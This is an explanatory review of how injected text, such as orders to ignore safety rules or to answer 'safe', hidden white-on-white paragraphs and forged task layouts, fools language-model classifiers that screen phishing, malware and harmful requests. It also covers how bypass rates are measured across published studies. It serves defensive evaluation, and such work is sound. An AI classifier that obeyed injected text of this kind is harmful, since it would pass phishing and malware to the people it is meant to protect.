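# Injected instructions to ignore safety rules, and how they affect language models that detect harmful content

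## How language models classify harmful content, and where injected instructions enter

Prompt injection can get harmful material past an automated filter. Email services, chat products and security teams use language models to decide whether messages, web pages and files are harmful. Whoever wrote the material can add text meant for the model, such as an order to ignore its safety rules or a claim that someone has already approved the contents. If this works, the model labels the material "safe" and the filter lets it through.

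A *model classifier* is a language model that gives a piece of content a verdict, such as "safe" or "malicious". *Injected text* is the lines that the content's author adds to change that verdict.

### From raw text to verdict

A developer sets up a model classifier by writing its rules in ordinary language in a prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's classifier of the same name, divides that prompt into four parts: a set of guidelines, with numbered categories of violation and a plain description of what each one allows; the type of classification (a user's message or an assistant's reply); the conversation under review; and the output format. The developer writes all of these except the conversation, which comes from outside.

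The output format for Llama Guard asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, the violated categories on a second. Both words are single *tokens*, the units into which a language model's text is cut. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the developer can have a score as well as a label. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, computes it from the two label tokens alone:

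score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))

Content with a score below a threshold, typically 0.5, passes. Some classifiers return only the label, and then the label decides.

In an invented example, with invented numbers, a company uses such a filter on its staff's inboxes. Someone posing as the payroll department emails an employee, asking them to confirm their bank details on a linked page before Friday. The mail software extracts the sender's address, the subject line and the body as plain text. It pastes them into a prompt that already contains the company's definition of phishing and a request for a one-word answer, for a total of perhaps 600 tokens. The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "unsafe" as the next token, 0.05 to "safe", and the remaining 0.05 to other tokens. The score is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05), or about 0.95, so the software quarantines the email.

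The sender tries again, adding a paragraph in white text on a white background. A human recipient wouldn't notice it, but the plain-text extraction keeps it. The link and the request for bank details are unchanged. The model now assigns a probability of 0.15 to "unsafe" and 0.80 to "safe", so the score drops to about 0.16 and the email reaches the inbox.

The last step in that chain is ordinary code. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider family of models that evaluate content. It represents the evaluation as R = P(X, C), where X is the material under review, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples) and R is the result. The code produces a usable R by extracting a score or normalising a label from the model's raw output. If that output is a paragraph of apology, or nothing at all, the outcome depends on how the developer wrote the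 code to handle it.

### Guard models and prompted general-purpose models

A developer can train a model to classify harmful content or prompt an existing model to do it. A *guard model* is trained specifically to judge whether text breaks a safety policy. Llama Guard, for example, is the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, further trained on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. A *general-purpose model*, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, becomes a classifier only through its prompt. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with GPT-4 prompted in this way.

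Training gives a guard model a dependable output format. When Inan and colleagues gave the unmodified Llama 2 the same task on ToxicChat, a public benchmark of messages to chatbots, it produced only malformed answers. Training can also make up for a model's smaller size. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that label content under whatever policy the developer supplies. The test applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label for every policy. The smaller guard scored 43.6%, and gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%.

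Guard models mostly screen what users type to a chat model and what the model replies. Developers also use them to screen retrieved documents and the actions of AI agents. The categories of the first Llama Guard reflect the chat setting: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, drugs, self-harm and criminal planning. An ordinary phishing email fits none of these well. For filtering email and web content, and for triaging suspicious code or malware, a more natural choice is a general-purpose model prompted with a definition of what to look for. The distinction is less clear with newer guards such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral, which take the developer's own policy as an input.

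A model that reasons through a policy is slow, so OpenAI first runs smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its internal reasoning classifier then assesses.

### Why an injection is not a jailbreak

A *jailbreak* gets a model to produce output that its makers forbid. *Prompt injection* redirects a task that a developer has set. According to *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, prompt injection overrides the developer's instructions, while a jailbreak doesn't require the prompt to contain any. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, naming it after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison explains that the root cause of both kinds of injection is "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted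 input".

Someone who types an order to ignore all safety rules into a chatbot is trying to obtain forbidden text, and the harm would be visible in the reply. When the same order appears in an email that a classifier is reviewing, it is meant to make the classifier answer "safe". The harm is then the false verdict and whatever the software does because of it, even if no forbidden text appears anywhere.

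Refusal training, which teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, should be a poor protection against an injected instruction to answer "safe", since nothing about that word would trigger a refusal. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from tests of 185 injected tasks on 37 applications. With Llama 3 as the underlying model, injected tasks that stayed within usage policies, as making a filter return "safe" does, succeeded 48.44% of the time on average, compared with 13.29% for tasks that broke them.

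Cui and colleagues also found that injection succeeded 11.86% of the time against narrow laboratory tasks and 32.04% of the time against applications drawn from real use. Classifiers are among the narrowest applications, which suggests they may be less vulnerable. But neither percentage applies directly to them, because the study counted an attack as successful only when the output was relevant to the attacker's own task. An attack on a classifier can succeed while the model stays on its assigned task, if the model gives the wrong one of two permitted answers.

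OpenAI tests gpt-oss-safeguard separately for jailbreaks and injection. It considers both kinds of robustness less important for these models because it does not recommend them as the main models end users interact with. That reasoning seems right for jailbreaks but is weaker for injection, because a classifier still processes outsiders' text even if they never chat with it. In OpenAI's injection test, a user tries to extract the phrase "access granted" from the model against the system's instructions. The smaller safeguard model scored 0.512 and the model OpenAI trained it from scored 0.639, where higher is better. The test measured chat behaviour, so it does not show how often injected text changes a verdict.

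### One sequence of tokens

The developer's program stores the policy and the email as separate objects, but the model receives them joined end to end. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formally describes how this loses the separation between trusted and untrusted text. If s is the trusted text and u is the untrusted text, the model's input is the concatenation s‖u. An embedding function turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and the same token always gets the same vector. So the word "safe" in the company's policy and the word "safe" in the phisher's white paragraph start out with the same vector. The model also receives information about each token's position in the sequence, but position doesn't guarantee who wrote the token.

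The two texts then mix. At the point in the network where the verdict forms, a mechanism called attention computes a weighted sum over the tokens. Pant and colleagues split the sum by origin:

h = Σ (over trusted tokens) αⱼ W hⱼ + Σ (over untrusted tokens) αⱼ W hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector for token j, αⱼ is its attention weight, and W is a matrix learned in training. The same W applies to both sums, and both results contribute to the same vector h. In a useful classifier the second sum cannot be zero, because the verdict must depend on the email.

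Could the model still work out which text came from whom? Pant and colleagues give the lowest achievable error, when trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, as

error = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of vectors. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Perfect recovery needs a TV of 1, which is impossible for the starting vectors because policies and emails share a vocabulary. Deeper in the network, each vector also depends on its context, so the two kinds of text could in principle separate. Pant and colleagues assume that they never do so completely. This assumption is plausible, and it rules out a guarantee of perfect recovery. A model could still be seldom wrong, since a TV of 0.98 would mean an error of 1%.

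Developers of chat models try to distinguish the sources of text with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how several models represent these roles internally, and found that they tended to represent text written in the style of one role as that role, even when its tag named another. The experiments tested chatbots and agents rather than classifiers, but a classifier built on such a model inherits the same internal mechanisms.

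Databases had a similar problem and largely solved it. A parameterised query keeps a user's input in a slot that the database engine can never run as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that language models have no such slot, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The article gives an example close to a content filter, in which a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements and a candidate hides a request for approval in the CV.

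The result of Pant and colleagues does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, block attention from one to the other, or leave the decision to software outside the model. The last option suits an AI agent, because ordinary code can check the agent's permissions. It helps a classifier much less, because the developer wants the model itself to judge the content.

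### How the problem came to light

Two months after Willison named the attack, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured it on GPT-3, using 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications. Short handwritten inputs telling the model to ignore what came before made it print a hostile sentence chosen by the attacker in up to 58.6% of attempts, and a harmless string in 70%. Attempts to make it reveal the application's own prompt succeeded up to 23.6% of the time. Of the five GPT-3 versions compared, text-davinci-002 was the easiest to hijack, at 58.6%, and text-ada-001 the hardest, at 13.8%. Versions that were better at following instructions may also have been more likely to follow the attacker's.

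In that study the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced *indirect* prompt injection, in which an attacker without direct access to a system plants instructions in material the system will later process. The paper demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among others. It dealt mostly with hijacked assistants and stolen data, but it briefly mentioned that attackers could also deliver instructions in emails that automated spam detectors, a type of classifier, process.

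Inan and colleagues, who made the first Llama Guard, also warned at the end of their discussion of its limitations that, as a language model, it "may be susceptible to prompt injection attacks". Almost three years later, Kanwat pointed out that the warning did not cover what such an attack on a guard would look like or how to build a guard that withstands one.

### Four kinds of injected text

Injected text can change a verdict in four ways, and a single email may use several of them. An *override command* is an instruction to the model to disregard its rules or return a given verdict. A *false reassurance* is a claim, without an order, that the content is harmless, approved or authorised. A *forged task* imitates the layout of the classifier's own prompt so that the model judges a different passage from the one the developer meant. Injected text can also cause a *missing verdict*, which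 is a refusal, an error or a malformed answer instead of a classification, and badly written software may treat this as a pass.

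## How a fall in detection is measured

Researchers test a classifier on items whose correct label they already know. Two error rates describe how well it does:

miss rate = harmful items not flagged / all harmful items

false alarm rate = harmless items flagged / all harmless items

The detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. To find out what injected text does, a study runs the harmful items twice, once unaltered and once with the text added, and calculates

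bypass rate = items flagged when unaltered but not with the injected text / items flagged when unaltered

The bypass rate leaves out harmful items that the classifier already missed, since the attacker needed no injection to get those through. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, count successes this way in a comparison of eight classifiers. They call the result an "attack success rate", as most papers do, but other papers use that name for quite different calculations.

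### A worked example

Suppose a company tests its filter on 1,000 phishing emails, with these invented results:

| | Flagged with injected text | Judged safe with injected text | No verdict with injected text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged when unaltered | 560 | 200 | 40 | 800 |
| Missed when unaltered | 20 | 180 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 580 | 380 | 40 | 1,000 |

Detection falls from 80% to 58%, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 42%. The bypass rate depends on what happens to the 40 emails without a verdict. If the mail software holds them back, the rate is 200/800, or 25%. If it lets them through, the rate is 240/800, or 30%. Excluding them from the count gives 200/760, or 26.3%. The 58% detection rate counts only emails with an explicit flag. Software that also held back the emails without a verdict would stop 62%.

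Some studies exclude malformed answers from their figures, as Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) does. This does little harm if such answers are rare and unrelated to the injection. But the results would not show an attack that worked by preventing an answer.

Injected text can look suspicious in itself, and here it led the filter to flag 20 emails that it had previously missed. These offset part of the loss, so detection falls by 220 emails even though 240 lost their flag. If an injection made the filter miss 100 emails it had previously flagged and flag 100 it had previously missed, the detection rate wouldn't change, and only the bypass rate would show that the text had an effect.

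A classifier that labelled everything "malicious" would score a perfect 0% on both the miss rate and the bypass rate. To catch this, *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested injected text in security logs, included 80 harmless samples in every set of 200. At a company that receives 100,000 harmless emails a week, a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% means someone has 1,000 more emails to check each week.

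Moving the threshold on a classifier's score trades missed detections against false alarms. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the threshold a real system would use. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, planted notes in news articles to make language models file them under the wrong topic, and tested an alarm triggered by low model confidence. For a plain note, the AUROC on three models was between 0.90 and 0.93. Yet with the threshold set to raise a false alarm on about 5% of unaltered articles, the alarm missed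 36–73% of the changed verdicts. The models were nearly certain about most unaltered articles, so limiting false alarms to that rate meant flagging only very low confidence.

The same experiment shows how much the denominator matters. The note changed one model's verdict on 114 of 189 articles, and 76 of those changes raised no alarm. The alarm therefore missed 67% of the changed verdicts (76 of 114), but an attacker's chance of getting past both the classifier and the alarm was 40% (76 of 189).

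### When the verdict only gets milder

Many security tools have more than two verdicts. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested language models that rate files as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. They added a false cover story to malware and counted the results in two ways:

strict success = files that go from malicious to benign / files rated malicious when unaltered

soft success = files that go from malicious to any other verdict / files rated malicious when unaltered

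Attacks on GPT-5.5 Pro had a strict success rate of 0% and a soft success rate of 71.4%, because the model never labelled a malicious file "benign" when the text was added but often labelled one "suspicious". The two measures can also rank attacks differently. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a cover story presenting the malware as an academic sample had a strict rate of 40.0% and a soft rate of 68.6%, while one presenting it as an authorised security test had a strict rate of 51.4% and a soft rate of 60.0%.

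Which measure corresponds to the bypass rate depends on what the software does with each verdict. If it blocks only files rated malicious, every soft success gets through. If it also sends suspicious files to an analyst, a downgrade delays the check, because analysts usually start with the worst verdicts, but a person still checks the file. The two measures can also differ widely for guard products. When Li, Huang and colleagues added a sentence asking only why someone might make a harmful request, Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, gave a milder verdict on 19 of the 79 requests it had flagged, but only 7 passed outright.

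GPT-5.5 Pro's soft success rate of 71.4% may overstate the effect of the cover story. Choi and colleagues tested all three models on the same 35 files, chosen because Gemini had rated them malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files "suspicious" both with and without the cover story, and any of these among the 35 count as soft successes even though their rating didn't change. The strict rate of 0% doesn't have this problem.

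### The same items and the same amount of text

A study can't separate the effect of an injection from mistakes the classifier would have made without it unless it also tests the unaltered items. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reports "attack success" as the share of 1,000 phishing emails that a model let through with an override command added, but gives no figure for the same emails without the command. A comparison with different emails wouldn't solve this, since one batch may be harder to classify than the other.

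A classifier can give different verdicts on the same input. Li, Huang and colleagues therefore sent unaltered items more than once, recorded how often each classifier changed its verdict, and compared each attack's bypass rate with that figure. If a classifier changes its verdict on 3% of repeats, a bypass rate of 4% is weak evidence that the injected text had any effect.

The added text must also leave the content harmful. Adding the sentence about why someone might make a harmful request, which mentioned a teaching slide, led GPT-6 Astra to pass 56% of the requests it had blocked. But Li, Huang and colleagues point out that passing such a message is not necessarily a mistake, because asking about motives differs from asking for instructions. This problem is smaller with phishing emails, because the link works the same way whatever text surrounds it.

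A further control replaces the injected text with neutral text of the same length. Any added paragraph makes the harmful passage a smaller share of the input and moves it further from some of the classifier's instructions. In a long file, it may also push the passage past the model's input limit. Suppose that in the worked example a neutral paragraph of equal length lowered detection from 80% to 70%. Then 10 of the 22 points lost would be due to the extra text and 12 to the injection's content. The two causes also need different remedies, since a filter that looks for instructions doesn't reduce the effect of extra text.

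Removing an injection is a different control from replacing it, because removal also shortens the text. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) built pairs of emails for testing injection detectors by having GPT-4o-mini strip the injected text from attack emails, and told it not to pad what was left. The harmless email in each pair is therefore shorter, so a detector could gain some accuracy from length alone.

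### What harmless text does on its own

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) make the best case for such controls in *Know Thy Judge*. They tested four open models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful: WildGuard, ShieldGemma 9B, Llama Guard 3 8B and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. They used 100 replies from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Three human annotators judged half of these replies harmful by majority vote.

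They changed the replies in three ways, always leaving the original content in place. One change added a block of fake judging rules that ordered a "safe" verdict, which is an override command. Another appended a long passage in which the chatbot appears to decline the request and explains why safety matters. The last put passages of this kind both before and after the reply. The refusal passages contain no order to the judge and don't mention a verdict. The miss rates were:

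| Judge | Unaltered | Override command | Refusal after the reply | Refusal before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The override command had almost no effect. The refusal passages made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four detectors on unaltered replies, miss every harmful reply. If Eiras and colleagues had tested only a long passage containing a command, they might well have attributed the missed detections to the command.

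The effects also vary between classifiers. The appended refusal made ShieldGemma better, and only the version with text on both sides made it much worse. The appended passage doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate, while text on both sides left it unchanged. That classifier's miss rate reached 94% when Eiras and colleagues lengthened the appended passage to at least 8,000 characters, although it looks the most robust of the four in the table.

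That last result suggests that length matters but doesn't prove it. The passages were harmless but not neutral, because they were refusals, and a safe reply normally looks like a refusal. A longer passage therefore contained more refusal as well as more text. Testing filler on an unrelated subject at each length would have separated the two explanations.

The style of a reply can affect a judge's accuracy even when nobody is trying to fool it. Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the replies as bullet points, news reports or stories, then had people label them again. The new labels matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. In story form, the miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for the HarmBench classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard's miss rate fell slightly, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. If an injection also changes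 the tone of an email, some of the fall in detection may be due to the tone.

The override command did work on Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with 8 billion parameters, whose miss rate rose from 6% to 90%. Its false alarm rate also rose, from 16% to 90%, which means it reversed most of its verdicts. If it had simply obeyed and answered "safe" every time, it would have raised no false alarms. The study doesn't explain the reversal. Eiras and colleagues conclude that safety needs specialised judges, but one small general-purpose model is weak evidence for that, especially given how badly WildGuard, a specialised judge, performed.

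### Sample size and chance

With 50 harmful replies, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the rise in Llama Guard's miss rate from 4% to 8% after the appended refusal comes from two replies. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data. For 4 misses out of 50, it runs from about 2% to 19%, which includes the original 4%. For WildGuard's 50 out of 50, it runs from about 93% to 100%, so that result holds despite the small sample.

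Eiras and colleagues left out error bars because they ran the judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. This addresses variation between runs, but not the variation that could come from sampling a different 50 replies.

In the worked example, 200 of 800 flagged emails got through, and the interval around that 25% is about 22% to 28%. With 20 of 80, it would be about 16% to 36%. Small samples are enough when the effect is very large. In one of Kanwat's tests on a guard model, all 39 harmful requests got through, with an interval of 91% to 100%. Small samples are less useful for comparing models. Li, Huang and colleagues searched for working attacks on 50 requests and found them for 5 against Jev and 11 against GPT-6 Astra, and they note that a gap of this size could be due to chance.

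Testing the same items twice makes a change easier to detect in a small sample. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the items whose outcome changed and checks whether they changed in one direction more often than chance would explain. In the worked example, it would compare the 240 emails that lost their flag with the 20 that gained one. Choi and colleagues used it on their 35 files to see whether a more sceptical prompt helped. Fourteen files were classified as benign only under the ordinary prompt, and none only under the sceptical one. The probability of this result would be about 1 in 10,000 if the prompt made no difference.

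An interval can be too narrow if it ignores a source of random variation. Yao and colleagues set their alarm's threshold on one batch of articles and tested the alarm on another. On one model, the alarm missed 67% of the changed verdicts when they set the threshold with 100 articles, and 36% in a larger run that used 500. They then kept the larger run's test articles fixed and repeatedly set the threshold on random batches of 100. The share of changed verdicts it missed ranged from 24% to 64%. An interval calculated for a single fixed threshold would have left out most of this variation.

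The method used to calculate a confidence interval also matters when the observed rate is at or near 0% or 100%. The bootstrap, a common method, draws new samples at random from the observed results. In one test, the alarm missed all 192 changed verdicts, so every new sample also had a miss rate of 100%, and the bootstrap interval was 100% to 100%. The exact binomial interval was 98.1% to 100%.

### When the measuring instrument is itself a classifier

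Calculating any of these rates requires a correct label for each item. For phishing emails or known malware, the label comes with the data set. For a chatbot's replies, researchers often have a model decide what is harmful, and its errors affect every percentage they report.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares such judges with human labellers. The study ran five kinds of attack on four chat models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, and passed the replies through a judge called StrongREJECT. Human labellers then rated 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. They rated only 1,437 of these replies (22%) as harmful and the other 5,205 as harmless.

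Four other judges were then tested on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUROC values between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, so changing its threshold would not have made it reliable. Combining judges did not help much either, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong answer.

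This is far below the 83% accuracy that Eiras and colleagues measured for the HarmBench classifier on unaltered replies. Part of the gap arises because people labeled only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a difficult subset, not to everything a judge might see. The labels also can't be used to calculate a general miss rate, because nobody checked the replies that StrongREJECT had not flagged.

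Even so, errors on such a subset can distort a study badly. Some attacks try many versions of a request and count as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. One of them, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts. If all 10,000 replies were harmless and the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, it would flag about ten. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the correction and the lowest after it.

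The paper proposes a more reliable benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. Some of that improvement follows automatically from selecting requests by judge accuracy.

Its review of earlier work also credits RobustJudge, a framework for attacking model judges, with showing that optimised attacks could make judges label 100% of harmful outputs as safe. The August 2026 version of the paper that introduced RobustJudge, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), doesn't support this. It tests judges of quality, which score translations, summaries, code and answers to factual or mathematical questions. Eiras and colleagues did find a 100% miss rate for WildGuard, but they used fixed passages rather than optimised ones.

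RobustJudge's percentages don't translate into bypass rates either. When the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10, the framework calculates

manipulation = 0.1 × (change in the judge's score) − (change in the answer's measured quality)

and counts any value above zero as a success. The second term is there so that an attack gets no credit for improving the answer. But it also means that an attack can succeed while the score goes down. If the score drops from 5 to 4 and the measured quality from 0.6 to 0.3, the result is −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, a success. By this measure the strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time on translations. When the judge had to choose between the attacked answer and a good reference answer, the same attack succeeded 51.06% of the time, about what a judge choosing at random would produce. GPT-5's average success rate under attack was 82.82%, yet the average manipulation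 was only 0.12, equivalent to about one point on the ten-point scale. Li, Xu and colleagues themselves note that a changed score need not flip a decision, and a filter's verdict changes only if the score crosses its threshold.

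## Direct commands to ignore the rules or answer "safe"

The best-known form of prompt injection is an order to ignore all previous instructions. An attacker targeting a classifier can also name the verdict they want, such as "safe". These override commands worked well on early language models. They usually change few verdicts on newer models that detect phishing, malware or harmful requests, and sometimes seem to improve detection. Their effects are still large in some tests where the command appears to come from someone in charge, or where the classifier's task is unrelated to harm.

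### How a command could change a verdict

Suppose the sender of the fake payroll email adds a line ordering the filter to answer "safe". The order can only work if the model recognises it as an instruction, which is likely. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, attribute such attacks to language models' strong tendency to follow instructions in ordinary language.

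For the injection to work, the model also has to follow the line over the developer's request. Some AI developers train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to rank the system message above the developer's message, and the developer's above the user's. This ranking helps a filter only if the email is in a lower-ranked message than the rules, but many prompts put both in the same message.

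Finally, the command has to change the verdict token. In the earlier example, the model gave the unaltered email a probability of 0.90 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for "safe", or odds of 18 to 1. The command must reduce those odds by a factor of more than 18 to bring the score below 0.5.

The same line can also make the model more likely to flag the email. A real payroll department has no reason to give orders to a mail filter, so the command is evidence that something is wrong. The verdict depends on whether the model mostly follows the line or mostly treats it as part of the email it is judging.

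If a model changes its verdict because it is following the injected command, it should return whichever label the command names. The command should also work better when it seems to come from someone authorized to give it.

### Phishing emails with a command added

Hasan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 safe ones from a public collection. Their prompt listed five signs of phishing, such as an urgent tone and suspicious links, and asked for one of two labels. They then added the same line to the phishing emails, telling the model that its new task was to label all emails safe. Grok-3 missed 12.3% of these emails, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%.

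These rates include all 1,000 phishing emails, so any that the models would have missed even without the command make its effect look larger than it was.

The paper's accuracy figures limit how many such emails there could be. GPT-4o was 95% accurate on the 2,000 unaltered emails, so it made about 100 errors. Its miss rate was therefore between 0%, if all the errors were false alarms, and 10%, if all were missed phishing emails.

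Hasan and colleagues also measured false alarms on a separate sample of 170 safe English emails. Grok-3 wrongly flagged 24.1% of them, GPT-4o flagged 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4%. As a rough estimate from these rates, false alarms would account for all of the errors by Grok-3 and GPT-4o in the larger set, but only about 24 of Claude's 120.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered emails | Possible miss rate, unaltered | Estimated miss rate, unaltered | Miss rate with the command |
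|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 88% | 0–24% | about 0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 0–10% | about 0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 0–12% | about 10% | 1.3% |

On this estimate, the command fooled Grok-3, had a small effect on GPT-4o, and made Claude Sonnet 4 better at catching phishing. The estimates could be off by several percentage points because the sample of safe emails was small and may have been tested with a different prompt. An error of that size could account for the whole effect on GPT-4o.

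A second experiment by Hasan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They took 200 phishing emails that all three models had caught and had GPT-4o rewrite them in professional business language, keeping the original requests. After discarding failed rewrites, they tested the remaining 189 emails without injected text and then with each of six added lines, for a total of 1,134 altered emails.

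| Model | Missed, reworded only | Missed, reworded with an added line | Misses expected if the lines had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 (0%) | 18 of 1,134 (1.6%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 (4.2%) | 13 of 1,134 (1.1%) | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 (12.7%) | 33 of 1,134 (2.9%) | 144 |

The last column multiplies the misses without injected text by six. The added lines seem to have raised detection for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This is an inference from the paper's tables that Hasan and colleagues do not draw themselves, and it assumes that they ran both tests under the same conditions. The evidence is fairly strong for Claude but weaker for GPT-4o, which missed only eight emails without the injected text.

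Three of the six lines told the model to answer "safe", one of them in the name of a supervisor. The other three only claimed that the email was legitimate, that earlier warning signs were mistaken, or that security systems had verified the source. The paper pools the results, so one line could have been effective even though the average effect was weak. If all 18 of Grok-3's misses came from the same line, that line got 9.5% of its emails past the model.

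The injection tests by Hasan and colleagues contained no safe emails, so false alarms were impossible. Precision therefore stayed at 1.00, from which they conclude that the added text didn't increase false alarms. In the paper's conclusion, they also mention attack success rates of 10–40%, although the highest rate they report for either injection or rewording is 12.7%.

### Guard models mostly ignore commands

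Kanwat ran a cleaner test on Shieldstral, using only requests that the guard had flagged when unaltered. These were 75 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, all with scores above 0.9. Shieldstral still flagged all 75 after Kanwat added an order to disregard the text above. The result was the same when the order was written as a note and when it was placed inside an imitation of the guard's own instruction field. With 75 requests, the true bypass rate could still be as high as 5%. Injected text that imitated a complete second task, however, made Shieldstral label all 75 safe.

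A larger benchmark covered five guards. The table gives the bypass rate for whichever form of command worked best on each.

| Guard model | Harmful items flagged when unaltered | Highest bypass rate from a command alone |
|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 | 2.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 | 20.2% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 | 0.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 | 6.2% |

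Shieldstral's rate may be higher here than in the first test because the benchmark included items with scores as low as 0.5, and a smaller drop in score is enough to put those items below the threshold.

Kanwat had predicted that commands would get no more than 10% of items past any guard. ShieldGemma exceeded that limit, with a 95% interval of 14.3% to 26.8%. But it already missed 72% of the unaltered harmful items, and other kinds of added text also got harmful items past it, almost regardless of what the text contained. Its result is therefore weak evidence that it followed the command.

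Llama Guard 3 showed the opposite pattern. Adding harmless text with no command changed its verdict to safe on 41.2% of the items it had flagged, while adding a command did so on only 2.9%. The two kinds of text may have differed in length, but if the model tended to follow injected commands, the commands should have changed more verdicts than the harmless text did. It may have treated the command as a sign of harm.

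These commands told the guard to disregard the content but didn't name a verdict. In a smaller test on gpt-oss-safeguard, Kanwat added an order to answer "0", the developer's code for no violation. The guard then cleared 6 of 30 requests (20%, with a confidence interval of 10% to 37%). It cleared none when the added text only claimed that the content was safe. An order may work better if it asks for the exact answer that the software uses, but 30 requests are too few to show how much better.

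OpenAI's tests of its gpt-oss-safeguard models found some weakness to commands in chat. Both models scored lower than their originals on the "access granted" test in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). The larger model scored 0.728, while its original scored 0.780.

The gap was wider when the ban on a certain phrase was in the developer's message rather than the system message. The larger model's score fell from 0.909 to 0.789 and the smaller one's from 0.661 to 0.439. OpenAI had trained the safeguard models on conflicts between messages of different rank, and it says more research is needed to explain their lower scores.

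Further training as a classifier evidently doesn't guarantee more resistance to commands. But the smaller model, which did badly in OpenAI's chat tests, resisted most commands when used as a guard. The most effective command in Kanwat's benchmark got it to clear only 6.2% of the items it had flagged. This may be because a guard is supposed to judge the text it receives, while a chat model is supposed to respond to its user.

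### Newer models and a real malware sample

Li, Huang and colleagues tested direct commands on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, three versions of the Chinese model GLM-5 and the commercial classifier Jev. Each system flagged between 79 and 89 of 100 harmful requests when the requests were unaltered. When they added a command telling the classifier to ignore its question and answer "no", every system still flagged all the requests it had flagged before.

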